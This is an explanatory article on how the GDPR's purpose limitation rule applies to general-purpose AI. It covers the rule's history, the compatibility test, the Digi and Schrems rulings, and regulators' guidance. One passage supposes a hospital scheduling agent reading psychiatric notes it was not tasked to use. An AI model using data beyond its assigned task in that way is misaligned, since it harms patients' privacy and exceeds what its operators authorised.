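# Purpose Limitation as a Way to Limit General-Purpose AI

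## Purpose limitation and general-purpose AI in outline

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation must state why it needs information about people before collecting it, and may not later use the information in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. In the European Union the rule is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no fixed list of uses. The same model can draft letters, summarise medical notes, write code and sort job applications. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether the rule can limit such models and, if it can't, what should replace it.

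A clinic asks patients for their phone numbers so that it can remind them of appointments, and a year later it sells the list to an advertiser. The clinic collected the numbers honestly, and they are hardly secret, but the sale breaks the purpose limitation rule because advertising has nothing to do with why the patients gave them. Few patients would have minded if the clinic had used the list to tell them it was moving to another street. The rule leaves room for this because it forbids only incompatible new uses, and the GDPR lists factors for deciding which uses are incompatible. The clinic could have asked the patients to consent to the sale.

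### The rule and its history

Purpose limitation has two parts in Article 5(1)(b), which appears in *CHAPTER II* as published by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority. The first, purpose specification, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The second, compatible use, bars later processing that is incompatible with those purposes, though archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the proper safeguards are in place. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, describes the aim as preventing "mission creep", the gradual spread of data into uses that nobody mentioned when the data were collected.

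Several other duties depend on the stated purpose. An organisation may collect only the data that its purpose requires and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The clinic needs a phone number to send reminders, but it doesn't need to know the patient's religion or keep the number for decades after the patient has moved away. Without a stated purpose, there is no way to judge how much data is too much. For this reason, the Article 29 Working Party warned that eroding purpose limitation would also erode the related principles.

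The idea of purpose limitation dates from the early 1970s, when governments and companies were moving their files onto computers. In 1973 a committee advising the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare concluded in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. One of its main worries was that the Social Security number was gradually becoming an all-purpose personal identifier. The third of its five proposed principles of fair information practice was that individuals must have a way to stop an organisation from using information about them for a new purpose without their consent.

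European and international bodies adopted the idea in their own texts over the next decade but loosened it. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), an organisation must name its purpose no later than the time of collection, but it may also use the data later in ways "not incompatible" with that purpose, so long as it specifies each change. A year later, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually called Convention 108, put much the same test into a treaty. The individual's consent, central in 1973, had become one of several ways to permit a new use. This change matters for AI because a strict consent rule would leave developers very little room to reuse old data for training.

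The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 added a requirement that the purpose be "explicit" and applied the rule to both public bodies and private companies. Member states had to turn the directive into national law, and they did so unevenly. According to the Article 29 Working Party, Belgium in certain cases asked what the person could reasonably expect, Germany and the Netherlands weighed interests against each other, and Britain and Greece treated the question as part of general fairness and transparency. Enforcement was also weak. The French authority fined Facebook only 150,000 euros in 2017 (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*). The GDPR replaced the directive with a single regulation and much larger fines, and kept the rule almost word for word. The United States, where the 1973 principles came from, applied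 them seriously only to government and credit reporting.

Purpose specification also has constitutional standing in the EU. Article 8(2) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000 and with the force of a treaty since December 2009, requires that personal data be processed "fairly for specified purposes". An ordinary EU law therefore cannot simply drop the duty to state a purpose. The article does not mention compatible use, so legislators probably have more freedom to change that half of the rule.

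### Whom and what the law covers

Article 4 of the GDPR, reprinted in CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names and phone numbers, as well as location data or an online identifier that points to someone only indirectly. Processing means practically anything one can do with such data, from collecting and storing them to passing them on and erasing them. The Article 29 Working Party noted that purpose limitation still applies to personal data that are already public, which is important for AI developers because they take much of their training text from the open web.

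The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it has the main responsibility. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Hoofnagle and colleagues give the example of a company that hires a second company to survey its customers. The second company gathers and analyses the answers, but the first is the controller because it gave the instructions.

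A supervisory authority is an independent public body that enforces the law. In France it is the CNIL, and in Luxembourg it is the CNPD. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its authority is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Much everyday compliance work is documentation. In its checklist, the ICO tells organisations to record their purposes, include them in the privacy information they give people, and review their processing regularly. An organisation that plans a new purpose must check that it is compatible with the original one or get specific consent, unless the new purpose is an obligation or function set out in law.

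### What makes a model general-purpose

A machine-learning model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer has it predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it by hand, an approach called self-supervision. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as medical dialogues, to fit the model to a task or a style of answering. Deployment means putting the model to use, in an app or through a connection that other companies' software can call. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

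The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI separately from data protection, defines a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). The definition, quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however it reaches the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product based on such a model. Under *Recital 100*, the product counts as general-purpose if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject qualifies, but a tool that uses the same model and can only translate restaurant menus would not.

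General-purpose AI, as defined above, is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to specify a purpose before processing starts. A developer who gathers text this year cannot know what a customer will build with the finished model two years later, and the model is valuable largely because nobody had to decide its uses in advance. The developer can give "training a general-purpose AI model" as the purpose, but whether that is specific enough is one of the main points of dispute, because such a broad purpose rules out very little. It also weakens the rule that only necessary data may be processed, since almost any text might help a model that is meant to do almost anything.

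The dispute over purpose limitation began before today's models. In the 2010s, the principle also applied to researchers who mined large datasets for unexpected patterns. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, recounts that most of the academic literature judged the principle incompatible with these researchers' methods. Hoofnagle and colleagues likewise saw "great tension" between the GDPR and the business models of machine learning. The Article 29 Working Party had taken the opposing view in 2013, calling it a dangerous mistake to weaken the principle merely because data processing had changed and the principle had become harder to apply.

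### Four things a purpose could bind

Much of the disagreement comes from people attaching the stated purpose to different things: the data, the trained model, the product as its seller markets it, or the individual actions of a system while it runs. A scenario from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier helps to separate them. Researchers at a university hospital record the voices of psychiatric patients, who consent to clinical research, and train a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech. An insurance company then wants to use the results to assess the risk of people who call its hotline.

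A limit on the data stops the hospital from handing the recordings to the insurer. The GDPR takes this approach, but only for personal data. If the hospital anonymises the recordings so well that nobody can identify the patients, the GDPR no longer applies, and the insurer can obtain the dataset and train its own model.

The hospital could also keep the recordings private and sell the trained model. The model's weights are derived from thousands of voices, but the scenario assumes they identify none of the patients, so the GDPR does not prevent the sale. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a limit on the model itself that would prevent it. Under their proposal, a model could be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, whether or not its weights count as personal data.

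A limit on the product depends on how the seller describes its purpose. If a company packages the model as a diagnostic aid for psychiatrists and says so in its instructions and advertising, the law can attach duties to that declared use, as the AI Act does. The same weights might be used in two products with different declared purposes and therefore different duties. The origin of the training data does not affect the classification.

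Once a system does more than answer questions, its actions need separate consideration. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, data sources and other software. The AI Act has no special category for agents, but the European Commission considers that they typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems. The hospital might, for example, give an agent access to its appointment book and patient files and ask it to fill cancelled slots. The agent might then read the psychiatric notes to guess which patients are likely to be at home. The hospital holds the notes lawfully and the product does what its maker advertised, but using the notes this way is not part of the task. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make a similar distinction between access control, which determines what data a system may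 reach, and action control, which determines what it may infer and do when it acts. The terms are their own, and other writers divide the field differently.

Purpose limitation in the GDPR binds only the processing of personal data, so it applies at some stages of a model's development and use but not others. Training on identifiable patients' data is processing, and so is the insurer's calculation about a particular caller, even if the sale of the model in between was not. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that the caller gains much from this, because someone who needs insurance can hardly refuse consent. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, as well as police work against crime, for which the EU has separate rules. Using a general-purpose model to write malicious software does not violate the principle if no personal data is involved, even if the use is far from what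 the developer intended. Limiting what AI systems do in general, beyond what they do with information about people, requires a different rule or at least an extended one.

People have taken four positions on this problem. Data protection authorities such as the CNIL hold that the existing rule can work if controllers state a purpose for each stage of a model's development and use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend the rule so that a trained model stays tied to the purposes behind its training data. In the AI Act, EU legislators made the strictest duties for a system depend on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares. Critics of purpose limits would not apply them to general-purpose AI and would rely instead on controls that do not require anyone to name the uses in advance.

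## How the GDPR tests a purpose and a change of purpose

An organisation has to pass one test when it collects personal data and another if it later wants to use the data for a different purpose. The fullest account of both tests is still the Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion (WP203), which interpreted the directive that the GDPR replaced. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that such guidance is not legally binding but is central to how supervisory authorities work.

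### Specified, explicit and legitimate

A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough for an outsider to tell which uses of the data it covers. The Article 29 Working Party gave "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of phrases that are usually too vague unless the organisation adds detail. A shop could describe almost any analysis of its customers as "improving users' experience".

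How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the situation. A boutique that mails a paper catalogue to its 200 customers can explain its purpose in a sentence or two. A retailer that sells across Europe and uses software to personalise its offers has to explain far more, including the criteria it uses to profile people. But the Working Party warned that a long, legalistic notice can be counter-productive if it consists mostly of disclaimers.

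A controller may group related operations under one overall purpose. For a benefits office, "processing your claim" covers checking the applicant's identity, testing eligibility and consulting other agencies' records, all of which the claim requires. But a controller should not use one broad label to justify activities that are only remotely related. This is a problem for a developer whose stated purpose is "training a general-purpose AI model". Funta and Kohlenz doubt that even "machine learning" is specific enough, because people must be able to foresee what will happen to their data and can learn little about that from the name of a technique. Supervisory authorities have been more accommodating in their guidance on AI.

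A purpose is explicit if the organisation expresses it clearly enough that its staff, the supervisory authority and the people concerned all understand it the same way. Organisations usually do this in a privacy notice, but the law prescribes no form, and sometimes the context is enough. For example, someone who orders a heating system knows why the installer wants an address. If the installer also intends to send advertisements, it has to say so.

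To be legitimate, a purpose must comply with employment law, consumer law, the ban on discrimination and any other law that applies, as well as data protection law. The Article 29 Working Party imagined a business that sends bigger discount coupons to customers with Asian surnames, so that white customers pay more. That purpose would be illegitimate even if the business announced it on the front door.

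When a notice is vague, contradictory or misleading, one must, in the Working Party's view, reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect, and a document carefully drafted by the controller's lawyers does not settle the matter. A company that writes a very broad notice to keep its options open may therefore have less freedom to use the data than it hoped.

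Under settled law, a controller must identify its purposes no later than the moment of collection and must state them clearly. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*. The Court did not say how much detail is enough, which is the harder question for AI.

### What a vague purpose does to the other duties

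The GDPR allows processing only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent, the performance of a contract or the controller's legitimate interests. As the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out in *Digi*, every ground except consent requires the processing to be necessary, and it can only be necessary for some purpose. Consent also depends on a purpose, because people must give it for "one or more specific purposes". So do the duties to limit the data, to delete them once they are no longer needed and to tell people about the processing.

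Suppose a company keeps records of its customers' enquiries. The GDPR imposes the same duties whichever purpose the company states, but those duties restrict it much more under some purposes than under others.

| Duty | Stated purpose: answering questions about orders | Stated purpose: improving our services |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The company needs to read the order record. It doesn't need to analyse the customer's mood. | Almost any analysis might improve something. |
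| Data minimisation | Staff can leave out the customer's date of birth. | No detail is clearly surplus. |
| Storage limitation | The need ends when the company has dealt with the order and any complaint. | Services can always improve, so no end date follows. |
| Transparency | Customers can predict who will read their messages and can object to other uses. | Customers can't tell whether the purpose includes training a model. |

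Some limits apply even to a broad purpose, as a case about Meta's advertising shows. In 2018 Meta's Irish company introduced new terms of service for Facebook in the EU, which people had to accept to open or use an account. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, accepted them. He then regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay people, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). He sued, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how far the GDPR restricts the use of personal data for such advertising.

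In *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on two points. First, data minimisation forbids a social network to combine and analyse all the personal data it has obtained, on its own platform or elsewhere, for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) reports the court's reasoning that keeping users' data indefinitely to target advertisements interferes disproportionately with their rights, and 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* describes the same objection to using all the data regardless of how sensitive it is. Second, although Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had gathered from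 outside websites and apps.

Meta had declared advertising as a purpose, so the case was not about a secret change of purpose. The Court relied on data minimisation and, for the panel discussion, on the special rules for sensitive data, rather than on Article 5(1)(b). A developer with a valid purpose for training a model would presumably face the same objection if it used all the data it held indefinitely, although the ruling sets no specific time limit and the case did not concern training. Consent would not lift these limits either, because the principles in Article 5 still apply after a person has agreed, as Hoofnagle and colleagues explain.

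The court's second answer stops a company from treating one public remark as permission to process *other* data on the same subject. It doesn't decide when someone may reuse the remark itself, which is what a developer who copies text from the web would want to know. noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement by the campaign group that Schrems founded, presents the ruling as broader than it is, as limiting public data to the purposes for which people published them.

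### When a new use is compatible

In everyday speech, "further processing" suggests a new use. In the GDPR it means anything that happens to the data after collection, including merely storing them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Digi* that compatibility becomes an issue only if the purpose of the later processing differs from the original one. Article 6(4) then lists five factors for the controller to consider:

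- the link between the old purpose and the new one. The further apart they are, the harder the new use is to justify.
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller. This includes what a reasonable person would have expected and whether that person had much choice about handing over the data.
- the nature of the data. Health, religion and criminal convictions call for more caution, and harmless data can also support sensitive guesses, as when a shop infers from someone's purchases that she is pregnant.
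- the possible consequences for the people concerned, good and bad. The Article 29 Working Party also counted distress at losing control of one's information.
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

The European Commission's draft of the GDPR would have allowed a controller to use data for an incompatible purpose if it had a new legal ground other than legitimate interests. The Article 29 Working Party objected that this would take the substance out of the purpose limitation principle, and it proposed a list of factors for judging compatibility instead. The final Article 6(4) is close to that list, so a new legal ground does not by itself make an incompatible use lawful.

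The factors have no fixed weights, and "inter alia" in the text means that others may count too. A controller can do well on most of them and still fail the test. In one of the Working Party's examples, a school gives the contact details of pupils aged 8 to 13, and of their parents, to a charity that runs a very good course on internet safety. The aim is close to the school's own and the children benefit, but the Working Party leaned towards incompatibility because the school could have told the families about the course itself, without passing on anyone's details. The controller makes this assessment first, and an authority or court may later disagree, so a business planning an expensive training run can't be sure that its own assessment will stand.

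*Digi* is the leading judgment on how the factors work. In April 2018 a technical failure affected a server at Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider. Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors, and then forgot to delete it. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security holes to report them, got into personal data on about 322,000 people and told the company. Digi fixed the fault, paid the hacker a reward and reported the breach. The Hungarian authority fined it 100 million forints, about 248,000 euros. The authority considered that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

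Digi went to court in Budapest, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as the original data because it kept subscribers' information accessible until engineers had corrected the errors, while the authority argued that testing was a separate purpose. The judges told the Budapest court to treat the copy's purpose as testing and correcting errors, which they found compatible in principle with the subscription contracts for which Digi had collected the data. Errors in the database could disrupt the service that customers were paying for, and customers would hardly be surprised that their provider repairs its systems. The judges saw no sign in the file that the data were sensitive, that the tests had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but the Budapest court had to check this.

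But the storage limitation principle forbade Digi to keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required, and the Court considered it irrelevant that the company had kept it through an oversight. A use can therefore pass the compatibility test and become unlawful later. The Court also summarized the five factors as a test for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old purpose and the new processing. Repairing a customer database has such a link to serving the customers in it, but whether training a model has one will depend on the model.

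### Consent, legislation and research

A controller can avoid the test by obtaining consent, but only if people have a real choice. The Article 29 Working Party compared two uses of photographs. In the first, which is acceptable, a small trekking company asks the people in pictures from an old trip whether it may post the pictures on its website, and uses only those of people who agree. In the second, a dominant photo-sharing site has promised that users alone decide who sees their photos. It then announces new terms that let it use every photo for any purpose, and treats anyone who doesn't remove their photos within 30 days as having agreed. The Working Party thought such consent was unlikely to make up for the change of purpose. AI companies that amend their terms to permit training on old uploads face much the same problem if they count silence as agreement.

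Legislation can also permit a new purpose. Under Article 6(4), the law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the aims listed in Article 23, which include national security and the prevention of crime. The Article 29 Working Party, writing about the equivalent rule in the directive, expected such a law to spell out the data, who may process it, the specific purposes and the safeguards against abuse.

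The presumption that archiving in the public interest, research and statistics are compatible uses applies only if the controller follows Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all to limit the amount of personal data. If researchers can do the work with data that no longer identify anyone, they must use such data.

The presumption looks attractive to AI developers, and its categories are wide. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that "statistical purposes" can be commercial and gave market research with large datasets as an example. But it wanted "functional separation", meaning that nobody may use the research data to make decisions about the individuals in them. Such separation may make the new use acceptable when a company analyses data to find general trends. A company that wants to predict what particular customers will do and act on the result will almost always need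 their consent.

Training a general-purpose model resembles trend-finding because the developer wants patterns in the language, not information about any one person. But others can use the finished model to make decisions about people, possibly including those in the training data. It is therefore unclear whether such training counts as research or statistics, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible with the original purpose. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, still under negotiation in late 2026, would change that presumption.

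### Does a compatible use need its own legal ground?

Lawyers disagree about whether a new use that passes the test needs a separate legal ground. The GDPR's recitals explain its articles but are not rules in their own right. Recital 50 states that a compatible use needs no legal ground separate from the one that allowed the collection. Read literally, this lets a company that collected data to perform a contract rely on that contract for every later compatible use.

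The Article 29 Working Party had taken the opposite view under the directive, that a change of purpose must be compatible with the original purpose and must also have a legal ground. *Digi* supports this view but does not settle the question. The Court of Justice of the European Union stated twice that any processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and also satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. It quoted the disputed sentence of Recital 50 among the legal texts but did not discuss it. A defender of the literal reading can reply that the original legal ground carries over and so satisfies Article 6.

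That reply is hard to reconcile with the wording of the legal grounds. Consent covers only the specific purposes a person agreed to. Processing on the contract ground must be necessary for the contract, and training a model rarely is. The stricter reading fits the articles better, and a cautious company would follow it. A fair objection is that this reading leaves the sentence in Recital 50 with almost no effect. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

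### A worked example: customer-service transcripts

A broadband company keeps transcripts of its customers' calls and chats. Its privacy notice gives the purpose as answering questions and handling complaints. The company now wants to train its website's support chatbot further on the transcripts, and to sell them to a developer who is training a general-purpose model. Neither *Digi* nor *Schrems v Meta* dealt with similar facts, so the outcome depends on applying the factors.

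The sale plainly changes the purpose, but the company might argue that tuning the assistant does not, because the assistant also answers customers' questions. It should still expect to go through the compatibility test for the assistant, as Digi had to despite a similar argument. Funta and Kohlenz likewise consider that reusing customer data to train a model typically has a different aim from the one the data was collected for. They would examine training, validation and use of the model separately, since each may involve a change of purpose.

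The assistant is fairly closely linked to the original purpose because it will handle the same kinds of questions about the same routers and bills. The link is still weaker than in *Digi*, where the tests helped maintain the service for the customers whose data the company had copied. Here, most of the benefit goes to people who will call next year. The general-purpose model has hardly any link to the original purpose, since the developer wants the transcripts because they are natural conversation, and the model may write poems or legal letters.

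As for context, many companies play a recorded message that they may use calls "for training purposes". Callers who heard it a few years ago would have assumed this meant training new staff. They might accept the company training its own software on their complaint about a slow connection, but few would expect the complaint to be sold. They also had little choice about calling, since someone whose internet has failed has to contact the provider. The Article 29 Working Party advised a stricter assessment where people lacked freedom of choice.

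The nature of the data counts against both plans. Transcripts are free text, and people say unpredictable things when they are upset. One customer explains that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, and another is closing his late wife's account. Article 9 also gives health details special protection, and the company can't know which transcripts contain them until it has searched them all. This is somewhat less of a problem for the assistant, because the company could select only chats about technical faults. A buyer who wants varied conversation would have less use for that narrow selection.

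The consequences differ more sharply. If the company tunes its own assistant, the main danger is that the assistant will repeat one customer's address or troubles to another. The company can test for this and withdraw the assistant if it happens. If it sells the transcripts, a different controller holds them and may use them to train a model that thousands of other businesses use. The Article 29 Working Party treated a transfer to another controller, in another context and with unknown consequences, as a concern in itself, and held that uncertain effects make compatibility less likely.

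Safeguards can make up for some weaknesses. For the assistant, the company could remove names, numbers and addresses, filter out sensitive passages, tell customers in advance and let them opt out. It should keep the training copy away from staff who decide on refunds or debts, and delete it when the work is done, which Digi failed to do. For the sale, it could add a contract that forbids the developer to identify anyone. The Working Party gave weight to such a contract where a vehicle registry passed owners' details to a car manufacturer for a safety recall, but that contract allowed only one use. A contract for general-purpose training can't restrict use that way without defeating the point of the purchase. Full anonymisation would take the transcripts outside the GDPR, but free text is hard to anonymise because a caller's story may identify the caller even without a name.

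With these safeguards, tuning the assistant is probably compatible. An authority could still disagree, particularly if the company skipped the filtering or told nobody. The company's legal ground would then depend on how the dispute over Recital 50 is resolved. On the literal reading, the company could keep relying on its contracts with customers. On the stricter reading, it would need a new ground, most likely its legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the customers' interests.

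The sale is probably incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, and a new clause in the terms of service would not change that. The company would need specific consent from customers who could refuse and still get support. The transcripts also include its support staff, and employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. The developer, as the controller of its own training, would also need a specified purpose and a legal ground. It might try to invoke the presumption for research or statistics, but the law is unclear on whether it could.

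## The regulators' view: state a purpose for each stage

Data protection authorities in France and Britain think that developers of general-purpose AI can follow the purpose limitation rule as it stands. In their view, each operation on personal data, such as collecting web pages or answering a customer's email, has its own purpose, and a general-purpose model involves a series of these operations. The developer that trains the model doesn't need to know what a customer will build, because the customer will normally be the controller of that later processing and will have to state a purpose for it then. The developer only has to explain what it is doing now, and it knows what kind of model it is training, what the model should be able to do and whether the model is for sale.

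This approach needs no new legislation, and it keeps the other data protection duties working at each stage. The British authority's *Generative AI second call for evidence* (ICO, 2024) gives the example of a developer that trains a model and then builds an app with it. The developer has to document the two purposes separately, because otherwise it can't work out which data each one requires or explain to people what is happening to their information. Separate purposes also make it easier to see which organisation is responsible for which stage. If purpose limitation applied only once somebody had a definite use in mind, it would miss the training of general-purpose models. In its *Public consultation* (2024), a summary of comments on its draft guidance, the French authority (CNIL) considers it crucial to regulate that stage because it involves the most data.

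### The CNIL's three situations

The CNIL has given developers the most detailed instructions, in a how-to sheet on defining the purpose of a training dataset. In the simplest of its three situations, the developer already knows how someone will use the system. For example, an organisation might train software to measure how busy trains are, using photos it collects of trains in service with passengers on board. If measuring passenger numbers is a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, then so is training software to do it. The training and the later use are still separate processing operations, and the organisation has to check the legal ground, the notice to passengers, the amount of data and the storage period for each. A developer with several definite uses in mind can list them all.

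The second situation is general-purpose AI, where nobody has settled on a use yet. Here the CNIL requires the developer to do two things. It must name the type of system, such as a large language model or a computer vision system, in terms that the people concerned can understand. It must also list the system's technically feasible capabilities, meaning those it can reasonably foresee during development. The sheet gives examples of wordings that pass and wordings that fail, shortened here:

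| Stated purpose | Specific enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and computer code, translate, summarise, correct and classify text | Yes | Gives type and capabilities |
| A voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender | Yes | Gives type and capabilities |
| A computer vision model that can detect vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture and road signs | Yes | Gives type and capabilities |
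| Development of a generative AI model | No | Gives no capabilities |
| Development and improvement of an AI system | No | Gives neither |
| Development of a model to identify a person's age | No | Gives no type |

The last rejected phrase doesn't reveal whether the system will judge people by their faces, voices or writing, and so whose data the developer wants, though it tells an ordinary reader more about what the system is for than a list of things a language model can do with text. The accepted wordings are also unclear, because all three lists end in "etc." in the original and a reader can't tell what else they cover. A purpose must be legitimate as well as specific, and the developer of the voice model would also need a legal ground for processing recordings of people's voices.

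The CNIL recommends further details as good practice. A developer can name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, such as those that would make a system high-risk under the AI Act. The developer can also explain how it will release the model, for example as a free download or a paid online service, give examples of known uses, and list functions that the system's design excludes. A language model might handle only short texts such as social media posts, a vision system might be too slow to detect anything in real time, and a classifier's fixed categories might leave out emotions. Developers may discover some of these limits only in testing, and can add them then. An outsider would probably learn more from these limits than from the list of capabilities, although someone who later retrains the model might remove them.

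The developer should also remind the system's users that they have to define their own purposes as precisely as possible. The CNIL recommends that the developer take account of the risks of known or reasonably possible uses while building the system, even if another controller will be responsible for those uses.

In the third situation, scientific research, the developer may state its aim less precisely and fill in the details later, so many AI companies would like to count as researchers. The CNIL sometimes presumes that a project is research if a university or public research centre runs it or a public research agency funds it. A privately funded developer must in principle meet five criteria based on the OECD's definition of research and development: new results, original ideas, an uncertain outcome, a systematic method, and findings that others can reproduce or apply elsewhere. An experiment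 to test whether a training method works with less data could qualify if the researchers document it for publication. A company that trains a commercial chatbot and keeps its methods secret would have trouble meeting the last criterion.

These recommendations are not binding, and a controller may depart from them if it can justify doing so. The CNIL received 43 contributions on its first set of draft sheets in late 2023, most of them from companies and business associations. Some contributors thought the criteria for general-purpose systems were so flexible that they would undermine data minimisation and purpose limitation. Others called them too prescriptive, because nobody can predict a system's uses while developing it. The CNIL kept the criteria and replied that they allowed for this difficulty while respecting purpose limitation.

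*AI system development* (2026), a summary of recommendations by the CNIL, the French authority, returns to the second complaint. The CNIL denies that the duty to state a purpose is incompatible with training models that may turn out to have unanticipated characteristics. It says the duty must adapt to AI "without, however, disappearing". This is more a statement of policy than an argument, so the case depends on whether the accepted wordings work as purposes.

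### The ICO and its critics

Developers often gather training text by web scraping, using software to copy pages from websites automatically. The ICO divides the process into more stages. It treats compiling a collection of scraped data, developing a model and developing an application based on the model as three different purposes, even if one company does all three.

In the ICO's view, a purpose has to be clear to the organisation developing the model, the people whose data trains it, the people whose data it handles in use, and the ICO itself. A developer that states its purpose only as "developing a generative AI model" will probably struggle to explain which activities this covers, why it needs a particular type of data, or why its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The ICO accepted that purposes are harder to define at the early stages, but still expected developers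 to consider what types of deployment the model could lead to and what functions it would have.

The ICO also applied the second half of the rule, on compatible use. Training data are expensive to assemble, so developers like to reuse the same dataset for their next model. Each time, they have to consider whether training the new model is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. A key factor is what people could reasonably have expected when the processing of their data began. This gives developers an incentive to describe the first model vaguely, because a precise description makes it more likely that the second will count as a new purpose.

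When the ICO asked for comments, some respondents thought its analysis was too demanding. In the *Foreword and summary* to its response, the law firm Cripps describes purpose limitation as extremely important but argues that the traditional way of applying it can't work for generative AI. The firm thinks it is very hard to be explicit and specific about how a model will use personal data when it responds to unpredictable inputs.

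The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Purpose Limitation in the Generative AI Lifecycle* (2024). It asked the ICO to apply the principle only when an organisation adapts or deploys a model for a known use. Until then, it argued, "training a large language model" should be a sufficient purpose. An online retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own customer chats knows what it wants the model for and can easily tell its customers, whereas a developer that scrapes the web has no such relationship with the people whose data it gathers. For lawfully scraped data, the think tank proposed assuming these people's consent, on the grounds that the public now understands that such models need a lot of text.

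The retailer does have a much easier task than the developer, as the ICO had already acknowledged. But the remedy would let the largest collection of personal data go ahead with no purpose narrower than a product category. Assumed consent is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific and unambiguous.

Other respondents supported the ICO or doubted that developers were complying. Shoosmiths (2024), another law firm, welcomed the stage-by-stage approach as a way to exert some control over indiscriminate reuse. The publishers' association ALPSP (2024) agreed that each stage may have its own purpose but worried that many developers don't understand why they must state one. The British Copyright Council, which speaks for creators and rights holders, argued that a developer who had neither informed people nor asked for their consent was highly unlikely to have considered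 purpose limitation. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can have a definite purpose without disclosing it, though an undisclosed purpose would still fail the legal requirement to be explicit.

The ICO kept its position on purpose limitation in its consultation response of 12 December 2024, according to SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024). *The Law and AI*, a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, gives the reasoning. People must be able to understand why and how an organisation processes their data, and they are unlikely to expect it to be used to develop a generative model. If that is right, nobody can infer their consent from the popularity of chatbots. The ICO had not settled how much detail a stated purpose needs. It acknowledged that respondents disagreed about what counts as explicit and specified when training generative AI, and it was considering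 guidance on the question.

The response was a little more concrete about the interests that developers may rely on. Osborne Clarke's *ICO updates its views on using personal data in generative AI* (2025) reports that developers can't assume "innovation" or general benefits to society will be enough. They have to describe the benefits in detail and then make sure the model delivers them, for example by setting terms that restrict how customers use the model and enforcing those terms.

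### Paragraph 64 of the EDPB's opinion

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities and succeeded the Article 29 Working Party. Five days after the ICO's response, it adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked it whether models trained on personal data are anonymous, when developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what follows if the training was unlawful. It had not asked about purpose limitation, which the board addressed only in paragraph 64, among its general observations.

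Under that paragraph, an authority should first identify the processing activity it is examining. Different stages of development or deployment may be one activity or several, and different controllers may be responsible for them. The authority should then look at what the developer knows about the eventual use. Sometimes the developer can already state the purpose of deployment. If not, some of the context should still be clear, and the developer should consider how it shapes the purpose of development.

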